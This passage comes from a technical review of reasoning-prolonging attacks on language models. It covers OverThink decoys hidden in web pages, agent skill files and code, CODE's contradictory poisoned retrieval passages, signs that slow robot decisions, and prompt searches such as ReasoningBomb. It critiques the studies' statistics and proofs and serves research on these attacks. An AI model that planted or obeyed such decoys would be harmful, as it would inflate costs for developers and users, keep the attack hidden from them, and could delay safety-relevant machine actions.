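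An attacker usually can't write in a commercial model's reasoning trace, but Yang and colleagues point out that models take in outside text when they search the web or run code while reasoning. That text is normally marked as a tool result, so a model may be less likely to act on it than on text that looks like its own reasoning. In the prompt-injection competition described earlier, participants tried to get around this by placing forged reasoning inside ordinary content.

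### Crowded out or misread

These results have two main explanations. One is crowding out, in which the irrelevant material takes up reasoning or attention needed for the question. The other is misreading, in which the material changes how the model interprets its task. If crowding out is responsible, filler should do as much harm as a rival problem of the same length, and a bigger budget should help. If misreading is responsible, the content of the distraction matters more than its length, and a bigger budget may only prolong work on the wrong problem.

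Experiments with inserted thoughts mostly support misreading as the explanation. The models were free to keep reasoning after the inserted text, but they continued with the wrong question. Inserted rambling, which takes up tokens without introducing another task, did less harm than inserted reasoning about an unrelated question. However, Yang and colleagues didn't match the two for length.

Another test by Gema and colleagues also counts against crowding out, which predicts that accuracy falls as distractors are added. They worded the counting questions to resemble famous mathematical paradoxes, and in the controlled set-up o3 became more accurate as they added distractors. Their explanation is that o3 took the familiar wording as a sign of a hard problem, and that extra distractors made the wording harder to recognise, so o3 answered the simple question it was asked.

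Zhao and colleagues favour crowding out. In their account, the harmful words make up an ever smaller fraction of what the model attends to as the puzzle reasoning grows. Their finding that the refusal signal weakens with length is the best evidence for this, but their attention measurements suggest that something else happens too. If an attention head gives each earlier token t a score sₜ, the attention on that token is

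αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

where the sum runs over all earlier tokens, including the trace. Adding tokens to the trace makes the sum larger and so reduces the attention on everything else. But when one divides the attention on the request by the attention on the puzzle's text, this sum cancels:

attention on request / attention on puzzle text = Σ exp(sₜ) over the request / Σ exp(sₜ) over the puzzle text

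A longer trace therefore can't change the ratio merely by taking up space. The ratio fell by a sixth, so the scores must have shifted in favour of the puzzle. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, and the request comes before the trace, so the trace can't have altered how the model encoded the request. The shift must come from the state the model had reached by the end of the trace, or from the greater distance between that point and the prompt. The first would be a form of misreading, with the model by then treating the puzzle as its task.

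CatAttack doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because it measured wrong answers and response lengths but not how much of each trace was about the added sentence.

Combining two of these methods would give a clearer test. Researchers could give a model a harmful request, begin its reasoning trace with the same length of puzzle reasoning, rambling or reasoning about the request, and then let it continue for as long as it needed. If the puzzle and the rambling raised compliance equally, the volume of other text would be making the model lose track of the request. If only the puzzle raised compliance, the puzzle's content would be responsible. Repeating the test with larger reasoning budgets would show whether the model then returns to the request.

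## Controlled tests of decoy problems that raise cost but spare the answer

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) built a prolonging attack around decoy problems. The figures below come from a September 2026 version, which extended the attack to newer models. Like the rival seller in the car-seat example, the attacker can edit a page that an application will read but may not know what its users will ask.

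Let q be the user's question, z the outside text that the model reads with it, and d the decoy added to that text. R is the number of reasoning tokens, y the answer without the decoy and y* the answer with it. The attacker looks for

d* = the decoy d that maximises E[R(q, z + d)], subject to y* ≈ y

E stands for the average over repeated runs, since the same prompt produces traces of different lengths. The condition on the answer helps keep the attack hidden, because a wrong answer might lead the user to complain or inspect the page.

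### Which problems draw the most reasoning

Problems that people find hard are not always the best decoys. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens three models used on different kinds of problems.

| Problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision processes | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC (grid puzzles) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
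| 2024 mathematical olympiad | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |

A Markov decision process describes a series of states and rewards, and calculating the value of each state takes a lot of repetitive arithmetic. Solving one, like solving a Sudoku, involves many small steps that the model can check. When a check fails, the model backtracks and tries something else, which lengthens the trace. On a problem far beyond its ability, the model can't check whether a step is right, so it has little basis for exploring further.

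Kumar and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the kinds of problem also differ in how many steps they take. Making a decoy more laborious can backfire. In one printed trace, the model wrote that the full calculation would be extremely long, assumed it had worked out, and moved on.

Two problems of the same kind can also trigger very different amounts of reasoning, so the attacker has to search for a good one. Results vary randomly between runs, which makes a single run a poor guide. The researchers treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. They run each candidate decoy several times, score it by its average result, and have a second language model write new candidates based on the high scorers.

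The score is the average logarithm of the token count, which limits the influence of one unusually long run. However, the decoy with the highest score isn't always the most expensive. In an invented example, one decoy draws 2,000 tokens in one run and 18,000 in the next, while another draws 8,000 both times. The first averages 10,000 tokens and so costs the victim more, but it scores lower because its average logarithm corresponds to only 6,000 tokens.

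The decoy problem must be laborious, and the planted text must also give the model a plausible reason to solve it, because models are fairly good at recognising that a decoy is unrelated to the question. In some failed attempts, the model called the extra task inappropriate and answered from the rest of the text. Even when the attack works, a trivial part of the decoy's solution, such as a stray word, may appear in the reply, so "the same answer" means the same facts, not the same wording.

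### Tokens added and tokens multiplied

In the largest test, Kumar and colleagues added one general-purpose decoy, a Markov decision process, to the text accompanying each question. FreshQA contains factual questions with long Wikipedia articles, SQuAD contains questions about short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR contains reasoning problems based on stories. The table shows the results for o1, with the ratios recalculated from the token counts.

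| Questions | Reasoning tokens without decoy | With decoy | Added | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 12.5× | 91% → 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46.5× | 100% → 100% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 5.9× | 74% → 72% |
| MuSR, finding objects | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10.2× | 34% → 30% |
| MuSR, assigning teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6.4× | 56% → 64% |

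The ratio for SQuAD is nearly eight times the ratio for murder mysteries, but the decoy added only 14% more tokens. If a question normally takes b tokens and the decoy adds a, then

ratio = (b + a) / b = 1 + a/b

When a stays about the same, the ratio depends almost entirely on b. The paper's headline figure of 46× therefore reflects how little reasoning o1 needs for a SQuAD question more than how well the decoy works on that dataset.

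A small baseline also makes the ratio unstable. The published count of 160 is rounded to the nearest ten, so rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from 45 to 48. On FreshQA, o1's average without an attack is 570 tokens in this test but 920 in another table, presumably because the samples differ. Dividing the same 7,150 tokens by 920 would give 7.8× instead of 12.5×.

Several of the published ratios disagree with the token counts beside them:

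- For GPT-5, a decoy tailored to the text and then optimised raised the count to 15,500. The published ratio of 27.7× assumes a baseline of 560 tokens, but the table gives 640, which makes it 24.2×.
- For o4-mini, the counts give 36.8× on FreshQA and 8.5× on SQuAD, while the published ratios are 9× and 36×. The two baselines have probably changed places.
- For CatAttack, the method of adding irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, the count on o1 rose from 920 to 1,610. That is 1.75×, not the published 1.2×.

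None of these errors changes the overall finding. On FreshQA, the general-purpose decoy multiplied reasoning by 3.4 (Mistral's reasoning model) to 12.9 (Gemini 2.5) across the eight models with consistent figures. Grok had the largest absolute increase, from 960 tokens to 10,590. On the MuSR stories, DeepSeek-R1 used only 160 to 330 extra tokens, so it must have skipped most of the work.

Accuracy generally changed little, but Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% on MuSR's murder mysteries and Grok from 100% to 90% on SQuAD, while R1 rose from 36% to 46% on finding objects. The MuSR percentages are consistent with 50 questions per task, which would make Claude's drop seven questions.

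The decoys that made R1 reason the most did more harm to its answers. The optimised, tailored version raised R1's reasoning from 550 tokens to 12,800, but accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. A score for how well replies kept to the user's question also fell, from 100% to 80%. A reply that mixes in material from the decoy scores half, so this drop could mean that two in five replies did so.

Decoys also add more tokens when the requested reasoning effort is higher, because the model applies that effort to the decoy too. In a separate test, a decoy raised o1's token use from 350 to 4,940 at low effort, from 750 to 7,310 at medium and from 810 to 10,180 at high. The decoy added about twice as many tokens at high effort as at low, although the ratio was largest at low effort (14.1×, compared with 12.6× at high). A developer who raises the effort to resist other attacks would therefore pay more for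 each decoy that gets through.

### What 10,000 requests would cost

To convert these counts to dollars, suppose 10,000 requests include a poisoned page and use as many tokens as o1 did on FreshQA. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for short inputs, and reasoning counts as output.

| | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 72.7 million tokens, $727 | 76.0 million tokens, $760 |
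| Reasoning | 5.7 million tokens, $285 | 71.5 million tokens, $3,575 |
| Visible answers | 0.7 million tokens, $35 | 0.7 million tokens, $35 |
| Total | $1,047 | $4,370 |

The decoy adds $3,323, or about 33 cents per request. The reasoning costs 12.5 times as much, but the whole bill is only 4.2 times as large because the developer was already paying for long Wikipedia articles as input. *o1 Pricing*, a page on a price-tracking site, lists o1's own prices as $15 and $60. At those prices, the bill would rise from about $1,475 to $5,472, making it 3.7 times as large.

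With the short SQuAD passages and Astra's prices, the bill would rise 34-fold, from $111 to $3,789, but the added cost of $3,678 is close to the $3,323 added on FreshQA. Kumar and colleagues did not test Astra. These figures apply its prices to another model's behaviour, so they don't predict what Astra would spend.

How much the attack hurts also depends on how many requests read the page. If those 10,000 were 1% of an application's traffic and the rest cost the same as an ordinary FreshQA request, the total bill would rise by about 3%. Let f be the share of requests that read the decoy and M the factor by which the decoy multiplies the cost of one request. The total bill is then multiplied by

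1 + f(M − 1)

or 1 + 0.01 × 3.17 ≈ 1.03 here. An attacker who wants to do serious financial damage therefore needs pages that many users' requests will retrieve, or a target whose requests all draw on the same few documents.

### Other models, images and coding agents

An attacker who can't query the target often enough to optimise a decoy against it might use one made for another model. Kumar and colleagues tested whether decoys transfer in this way between every combination of o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They published only ratios for this test, so the token counts can't be checked, but ratios for the same target share a baseline and can be compared.

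| Model used to optimise the decoy | Ratio on o1 | Ratio on o1-mini | Ratio on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18.1× | 6.2× | 12.0× |
| o1-mini | 2.9× | 16.8× | 7.5× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4× | 4.4× | 10.5× |

Every decoy transferred to other models to some extent, but sometimes with a large loss of effectiveness. On o1, the decoy optimised on o1-mini was less than a fifth as effective as the one optimised on o1. On R1, the o1 decoy was more effective than the one optimised on R1, which suggests that the search doesn't reliably find the best decoy for its target.

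The researchers also put distracting material into images, such as labelled diagrams, facts in other languages or an unusual artistic style. They paired 15 altered images with 15 plain ones and asked simple questions, such as what to know about apples. Reasoning rose from 900 tokens to 2,000 for GPT-5 (2.2×), from 1,200 to 1,800 for Claude Sonnet 5 (1.5×) and from 1,400 to 3,800 for Kimi K2.6 (2.7×). Some of this extra reasoning may have been useful, since someone who sends a diagram about apples and asks about apples may want the model to read it.

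Coding agents, which write and edit software over many steps, read a lot of text their users did not write. Kumar and colleagues planted a decoy in one of three places: a project's README (the file that introduces it), its code, or a skill file (saved instructions for a certain kind of task). They ran 30 tasks for each place and checked the software with three automatic tests per task. The agents passed every test with and without the decoy. Decoys in skill files affected reasoning the most.

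| Agent (model) | Reasoning tokens, skill file | Output tokens, skill file |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 → 795 (4.3×) | 2,657 → 9,929 (3.7×) |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 → 622 (2.8×) | 2,495 → 10,545 (4.2×) |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 → 9,175 (12.7×) | 182 → 389 (2.1×) |

Judged by reasoning tokens, OpenCode looks far more vulnerable than Claude Code. But Codex and Claude Code did much of the decoy's work outside their reasoning, for example by writing extra files to solve it. If both columns count toward the bill, the decoy added roughly 7,300 to 8,700 tokens for each of the three agents. (The range allows for the possibility that the output counts for Codex and Claude Code already include reasoning.)

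The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that Claude Code is more robust. A decoy in the code increased Claude Code's reasoning only slightly, from 225 tokens to 253, but more than doubled its output, from 2,495 tokens to 5,314. A developer who monitored only reasoning tokens would miss most of that increase.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The figures without a decoy are averages across all three sets of tasks, so differences between the tasks may account for part of the rise. Passing three tests also doesn't show that the software was unchanged, because the planted text tied the decoy's solution to a minor detail of the product, such as a colour, which functional tests might not cover.

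### Whether newer models are more exposed

Kumar and colleagues claim that newer generations of models are more vulnerable. Among OpenAI's models, they compare o3-mini with GPT-5. Under attack on FreshQA, o3-mini used 2,180 tokens and GPT-5 used 3,610, which is 1.7 times as many, though the paper reports a factor of 1.3. Both models used 560 tokens without the decoy, so a higher baseline does not explain the difference.

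The other datasets support the claim less well. The table shows how many reasoning tokens the same kind of decoy added.

| Questions | Added for o3-mini | Added for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 1,620 | 3,050 |
| SQuAD | 4,760 | 2,790 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 4,270 | 4,740 |
| MuSR, finding objects | 3,590 | 3,690 |
| MuSR, assigning teams | 3,490 | 5,040 |

GPT-5 was less exposed than o3-mini on SQuAD and about equally exposed on one of the MuSR tasks. The decoy added more tokens for o1, the oldest of the three, than for GPT-5 on all five question sets, and about twice as many on FreshQA, so a comparison that began with o1 would show OpenAI's models becoming less exposed. The difference between o3-mini and GPT-5 may reflect size as much as age, since o3-mini is a small model and GPT-5 was a flagship.

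For Anthropic's models, the comparison runs from Claude 3.7, which used 1,710 tokens under attack, to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which used 3,900. This is a ratio of 2.3. Claude 3.7 used 340 tokens without the decoy, but the paper's text gives no such count for Fable 5, and the conclusion depends on it:

- If Fable 5 also uses 340 tokens without the decoy, the attack multiplies its reasoning by 11.5, compared with 5.0 for Claude 3.7.
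- If it uses 775, the ratio is the same for both models, although the decoy still adds more than twice as many tokens to Fable 5.
- If it uses 2,530, the decoy adds the same 1,370 tokens to both, and Fable 5 simply reasons more about everything.

The last case seems unlikely for short factual questions, so the decoy probably adds more tokens to Fable 5. It is unknown whether it also increases the token count by a larger factor. The paper also notes that newer models cost more per token, but that raises the cost of every request, with or without an attack.

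### Contradictions in retrieved documents

OverThink's decoy task is unrelated to the user's question, so a filter or a careful model could notice it. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lengthens the reasoning with on-topic text instead. It targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant ones to the model. The attacker adds a passage whose claims contradict one another. The passage states how many of its claims are true, but the evidence it gives for each claim implies a different number. A model that takes the passage seriously can't reconcile the two numbers and may recheck the evidence repeatedly.

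Three language-model agents build each passage. The first designs the contradiction, and the second turns it into fluent prose that the search system will rank highly. The third varies the style and keeps the version that makes the target model reason longest. The contradiction accounts for most of the increase in reasoning, and the style changes add less. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the average number of reasoning tokens rose from 1,549 to 7,446 with three conflicting statements and to 8,460 with four.

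The main test used 200 questions with numerical answers from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with one planted passage per question. The search system retrieved the planted passage every time. These are the results for HotpotQA.

| Model | Clean | Poisoned | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 20.9× | 24.8× | 50% → 75% |
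| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 6.9× | 20.7× | 57% → 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 24.7× | 43.5× | 54% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10.4× | 21.7× | 50% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 7.5× | 13.2× | 72% → 81% |

Different baselines again distort the comparison between models. R1's ratio is three times V3.2's, although the attack added fewer tokens to R1 (about 7,600) than to V3.2 (about 9,200). On MuSiQue, the ratios of averages ranged from 5.3 for GPT-5.1 to 21.6 for Qwen-Plus, whose average exceeded 70,000 tokens.

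The two ratio columns come from the same runs but average them differently. The ratio of averages divides the average poisoned count by the average clean count. The average of ratios divides the counts for each question before averaging, so questions with very small clean counts dominate it. In a hypothetical case, one question normally takes 100 tokens and another takes 1,900, and the attack adds 9,000 to each. The total rises from 2,000 to 20,000, so the ratio of averages is 10. The ratios for the two questions are 91 and 5.7, so the average of ratios is 48. The ratio of averages tracks cost, which rises tenfold. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger figures to their changes of style, but the method of averaging alone can produce such a gap.

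Accuracy rose, although contradictory evidence would normally make a question harder. A detail in the paper's appendix may explain this: one of the planted statements carries the "reference" value. If this is the correct answer, as it appears to be, the attacker has given the model the answer along with the contradiction, and the accuracy figures don't show that a contradictory passage leaves answers unharmed. A fairer test would compare the passage with a consistent one that contains the same answer and with a contradictory one that doesn't.

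An attacker using contradictory passages would also have to predict each question, find its answer and optimise a passage for it, whereas OverThink's general-purpose decoy can go on any page. But a contradictory passage is harder to dismiss, because a careful model should spend longer choosing between sources that give different numbers. A model trained to ignore such conflicts might answer quickly and wrongly when the disagreement is genuine.

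### Signs that slow a robot's decisions

A prolonging attack on a question-answering application mainly adds expense and delay, but a moving machine may have to act before the model finishes. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) studied models that decide what a vehicle should do based on a camera image. The attacker places a sign in the camera's view with readable text that invites long deliberation, such as a driving dilemma and a request to explain the decision.

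The researchers developed the text on Gemma3, then tested the four best versions on Gemma3 and two other models. For these tests, they digitally inserted the text into 3,000 road photographs that they had not used during development. In a further test, they printed a sign on A3 paper and placed it about two metres from a camera on a small robotic vehicle in an office.

| Model | Slowdown with the four texts | Delay exceeded in 5% of attacked cases | Slowdown with printed sign |
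|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 2.3× to 7.0× | 36.7 seconds | 2.0× |
| Kimi-VL | 1.2× to 2.2× | 29.5 seconds | 4.7× |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.8× to 3.1× | 69.5 seconds | 2.1× |

Gemma3 had the largest slowdown ratio, but Qwen3-VL had the longest added delays in the most extreme cases. For a moving machine, the added delay matters more than the ratio. The study doesn't report average times with and without the sign, so the slowdown ratios can't be recalculated. The ratios also vary with the sample: the first of the four texts slowed Gemma3 by 16.8 times on a subset of 100 photographs, but no text's slowdown exceeded 7.0 times on the full set.

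The content of the sign mattered. On that subset, a sign with a paragraph about community classes barely changed the response time, which stayed at 0.97 to 1.04 times normal. OverThink's text decoys, rendered as signs, also had almost no effect on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, though they slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 2.4 to 3.8. A decoy that works in a document may therefore fail in a photograph.

Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it caused enough delay, whether or not the driving decision changed. Their results therefore don't show that the signs leave the decision unchanged. In one example, before choosing an action, the model repeatedly wrote that the child in the sign's dilemma was not in the picture. This looks partly like a diversion attack, and a sign that confused the model enough could make its decision wrong as well as late.

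The study measured the models' response times but did not test them in a moving vehicle. In the example above, the model took 47.7 seconds with the attacking sign and 8.2 seconds with the harmless one. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about 660 metres during the longer delay and 114 metres during the shorter one. Even the undisturbed model would be too slow to control the brakes, so a sensible design would leave braking to a faster system and use the model for less urgent decisions, such as choosing a route around an obstacle. The danger from an added delay would then depend on what the vehicle does while it waits. A delivery robot that stops may only block a pavement, while one that keeps following its last instruction could hit something.

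## Search methods and planted triggers that prolong reasoning

OverThink finds its decoys by trial and error. Other researchers use different methods to search for prompts that prolong reasoning, and some plant the behaviour during training instead. Most attackers in this work are users who write the whole prompt, so they don't have to hide a puzzle in someone else's web page or keep the answer to another person's question intact. They are limited by their access to the model and the number of attempts they can make.

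### What each search requires

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute gradients, which show how changing the prompt would alter the probability of each token the model might write. The excessive reasoning attack (Si and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to build a suffix for the prompt. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack's three-part objective favours longer reasoning and a later end. The suffixes are gibberish, so they are easy to filter out, and customers of commercial models don't have the weights the attack requires.

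Two other attacks from 2025 need only the model's replies. In POT, a second language model repeatedly rewrites natural-sounding guidance to increase the number of reasoning tokens. ThinkTrap represents prompts as points in a continuous space, where an attacker can make small adjustments that are impossible with whole words. It searches a simplified version of that space and turns the results back into text. Liu and colleagues class the resulting prompts as natural enough to escape notice, but Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, describe them as hard to read.

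| Method | Access the search needs | What it changes | What guides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive reasoning attack | A model's weights | A suffix | Gradients |
| POT | Replies from the target | Guidance in the prompt | Number of reasoning tokens |
| ThinkTrap | Replies from the target | The prompt, as a point in a continuous space | The target's replies |
| Genetic algorithm | Replies from the target or a smaller model | The facts and question in a problem | Trace length and signs of hesitation |
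| ReasoningBomb | Weights of a substitute model | The whole prompt | Predicted trace length |

### Problems with missing premises

Wang and colleagues' genetic algorithm, listed in the table, exploits missing-premise overthinking, a weakness that Fan and colleagues described in 2025. When a problem lacks a fact needed to solve it, reasoning models often keep repeating their reasoning instead of replying that the problem has no answer. For example, a question might give the duration of a train journey and ask for the distance without stating the speed.

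Wang and colleagues link such behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which models repeat their reasoning to get a reward. If nearly every training problem has an answer, a model has little chance to learn that stopping can be correct. That would explain why an unsolvable problem draws more reasoning than a hard one, but their argument includes no test of this explanation.

Fan and colleagues removed premises by hand. Wang and colleagues automated the process with a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and alters candidates over many generations and favours the most successful. It first splits ordinary problems into a list of premises and a final question. It then breaks their logic in four ways:

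- swapping the questions of two problems
- swapping a premise between two problems
- deleting a premise
- adding a premise from another problem

After each round, the algorithm scores every candidate on the model's response:

score = α · (standardised length) + (1 − α) · (standardised number of hesitation markers)

The score combines a trace's length with its number of hesitation markers, which are words that signal doubt or a change of mind. Both quantities are standardised, meaning they are measured in standard deviations above or below that generation's average, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. With α = 0.5, a trace two standard deviations longer than average with an average number of markers scores 1. A trace one standard deviation longer than average and 1.5 above average in markers scores 1.25. The best candidates survive unchanged, and the others become parents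 with a probability that depends on their score. Wang and colleagues report that searching with this combined score produced longer responses than searching for length alone.

They tested the attack on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MATH, the altered problems produced responses up to 26.1 times as long as the originals and outperformed the handmade missing-premise problems. Like OverThink's 46×, this maximum depends on how briefly the model answers the unaltered problem. Problems that the algorithm developed on a small open model also worked against large commercial ones. Accuracy is not a useful measure of the attack, since an altered problem may have no correct answer; the harm is the extra computation.

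### How success slows the search

To score a candidate, the genetic algorithm has to wait for the model to finish reasoning. POT and ThinkTrap have the same problem, and it gets worse as the prompts improve. Let T be the time available, c the fixed overhead of each test, κ the time per token, L the length of the prompt and A the number of tokens generated for each token in the prompt. With average values for L and A, the number of tests N is then at most

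N = T / (c + κL(1 + A))

A more successful attack has a larger A, which leaves the attacker time for fewer tests. Liu and colleagues timed seven prompts of increasing strength on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The weakest took 23 seconds and the strongest took 191. An attacker testing one prompt at a time could therefore run 154 tests in an hour at the start of the search but only 18 by the end. This slowdown hinders the search but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker could test several prompts in parallel or stop each trace at a fixed length.

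ReasoningBomb avoids waiting for the full reasoning trace by predicting its length. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and this produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at the prompt's last token. Liu and colleagues collected about 1,000 puzzles, measured the length of the DeepSeek model's trace for each, and trained a small network to predict the logarithm of that length from the hidden state. A prediction takes the same time whether the full trace would have 500 tokens or 15,000.

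The reported prediction time is about 0.2 milliseconds per prompt. This seems too short for a 32-billion-parameter model to read a prompt, so it may include only the small network's running time. But even at a tenth of a second each, seven predictions would take less than a second, compared with ten minutes for the seven full replies.

| Test of the predictor | Correlation with actual length | Pairs of puzzles ranked correctly |
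|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model, puzzles used for training | 0.75 | 79% |
| DeepSeek model, held-out puzzles | 0.56 | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 71% |

The predictor loses accuracy because the puzzles are new, not because the model is. The middle row shows that on puzzles it had not seen, the predictor was no better for the model it was trained on than for Qwen. The paper's summary suggests otherwise because it compares a correlation of 0.75 on the training model with 0.56 on a different one. The attack is therefore more transferable between models than that comparison implies, but the predictor is less accurate, since a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation in length.

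The correlations also exclude puzzles on which the model reached a limit of 16,384 tokens. ReasoningBomb's prompts eventually drew longer replies than that on average, so nobody has tested the predictor at the reply lengths that matter most to the attacker.

### Training a model to write the puzzles

A rough prediction can be enough because ReasoningBomb only uses it to identify which of several prompts is likely to work best. The attacker is Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Liu and colleagues first trained it to imitate puzzles that fit a length limit of 128, 256 or 512 tokens, then used reinforcement learning. The attacker wrote puzzles in groups of eight, and its reward for each puzzle depended on how it compared with the other seven. Prompts over the limit received no reward, and a penalty kept the attacker's writing close to its original style.

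In early runs, the attacker settled on one successful puzzle and repeated it almost word for word, so the researchers added a reward for variety. They argue that a provider could otherwise save money by caching its processing of a repeated prompt. But caching would save only the cost of reading the prompt, which is a few hundred tokens at most, and the model would still have to generate thousands. Variety would matter more against a provider that blocked known prompts or reused whole replies.

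### Are the three properties necessary?

Liu and colleagues claim to prove that any practical attack of this kind needs amplification (a short prompt draws a long response), stealth (both prompt and response look like ordinary use), and "optimizability" (the search doesn't slow down as it succeeds). All three would help an attacker, but the proofs don't show that any of them is necessary.

The argument for amplification has two steps. For a prompt of fixed length, a higher ratio of output to input means a higher cost. When the output reaches a fixed cap, a shorter prompt gives a higher ratio. Liu and colleagues conclude that shorter prompts cost the provider more, but the first step holds the prompt's length constant and the second changes it. Their own formula for the cost of a request is

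C = aL + b(LG + G²)

where L is the length of the prompt, G is the number of generated tokens, and a and b are positive constants. If G stays at the cap, C rises with L. Suppose that a prompt of 60 tokens and another of 600 both drive the model to a cap of 32,768. The ratio falls from 546 to 55, yet the longer prompt costs the provider slightly more. Their conclusion does hold if the model keeps writing until its context window is full, because each token in the prompt then takes the place of a generated one.

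ReasoningBomb prompts written under the 128-token limit had an amplification ratio of 287 and drew 17,096 tokens on average, while those written under the 256-token limit had a ratio of only 104 but drew 18,759. AutoDoS, an older attack whose prompts average more than 5,000 tokens, drew 32,285 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than any version of ReasoningBomb did. The ratio matters in network attacks, where an attacker can send only a limited amount of data, but an attacker whose subscription limits the number of messages has little reason to keep them short.

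For stealth, the proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Δ, which measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from normal traffic. It relies on the claim that the best possible detector's error is at most

½ · exp(−Δ/2)

so that a large Δ would guarantee detection. This bound is false. Suppose that 1% of an attacker's prompts are gibberish that no ordinary user would ever write, and the other 99% are indistinguishable from normal ones. Δ is then infinite, and the bound puts the detector's error at zero. In reality, the detector can recognise only the 1%. If half of all traffic is malicious, its error is at least 49.5%. A second bound in the paper is correct, and it shows that a small Δ makes detection hard. Looking normal on this measure is therefore sufficient for evasion, but the proof doesn't establish that it is necessary.

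The theorem about fast feedback shows that a constant-time prediction is sufficient to avoid the slowdown, but leaves open whether it is necessary. The experiments suggest that an attacker could manage without one. When the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-8B for puzzles, with its thinking switched off and no search, the puzzles drew 13,904 tokens on average, about three-quarters of ReasoningBomb's best average.

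### How much longer the models reasoned

Liu and colleagues tested ten models: five open reasoning models, three commercial ones and two that don't write a separate trace. The eight reasoning models produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens in response to the 256-token version, but the counts varied widely.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, short factual questions | Reasoning tokens, ReasoningBomb |
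|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 534 | 20,127 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4,324 | 28,393 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 704 | 20,555 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 162 | 6,933 |
| GPT-5 | 1,209 | 6,671 |

Claude's full response averaged 24,701 tokens, so either it did most of its reasoning in the answer or the researchers counted only the summarized trace that Anthropic returns. GPT-5 reasoned far less than the open models, though it ran at medium effort. The averages for the commercial models come from only 15 of the 150 puzzle prompts, because the researchers wanted to avoid burdening those services.

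The paper reports that the attack makes responses six to seven times as long overall as responses to benign queries. The benign queries came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and SimpleBench, which has trickier questions about everyday situations. Responses averaged 1,158 tokens on SimpleQA and 4,267 on SimpleBench, and the mean of those two figures is about 2,700. The attack's 18,759 tokens are 6.9 times that mean, 16.2 times the SimpleQA average and 4.4 times the SimpleBench average.

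### A server under attack

Liu and colleagues also simulated a server that handles one request at a time, with SimpleQA questions as the normal traffic. When 10% of requests were malicious and the server allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response, those requests took up 64.3% of the computing time. If malicious requests make up a share f of traffic and use a share s of the time, each one costs

s(1 − f) / (f(1 − s))

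times as much as a benign request. Here that is (0.643 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.357), or about 16. This is far above the paper's six to seven because the simulation leaves SimpleBench out of the normal traffic. It agrees closely with the 16.2 for SimpleQA alone, although that ratio averages ten models and the simulation covers one server.

The result also depends on the cap. The last column below shows the highest multiple each cap should allow, calculated by dividing the cap by 1,158 tokens, the length of an average SimpleQA response.

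| Cap on response | Time used by 10% malicious requests | Cost of each malicious request | Highest multiple the cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 27.4% | 3.4× | 3.5× |
| 8,192 tokens | 43.0% | 6.8× | 7.1× |
| 16,384 tokens | 57.2% | 12.0× | 14.1× |
| 32,768 tokens | 64.3% | 16.2× | 28.3× |

Nearly every malicious response seems to run until the server cuts it off under the two lower caps. Many end before reaching the highest cap, so raising it further would probably add less length. Lower caps limit the damage but also cut off legitimate long answers.

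The result also depends on what ordinary users ask. If their questions were like those in SimpleBench, each malicious request would take 4.4 times as much computing time as a benign one, and a malicious 10% of requests would use about a third of the total computing time instead of nearly two-thirds.

Some of the simulation's figures seem inconsistent. If the server was always busy and benign requests took equally long in every run, losing 64.3% of its time to malicious requests should have cut benign throughput from 8.52 requests a minute to about 3.0, but Liu and colleagues report 4.28. This would mean that benign requests averaged about 5 seconds in the attacked run and 7 in the clean one. Each malicious request would then have taken about 11.5 times as long as a benign request in the clean run, not 16 times. In the run with 1% malicious traffic, malicious requests took up 20.7% of the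 time, which implies a multiple of 26, but this result appears to come from a single malicious prompt among 100 requests.

### Each attack in its own setting

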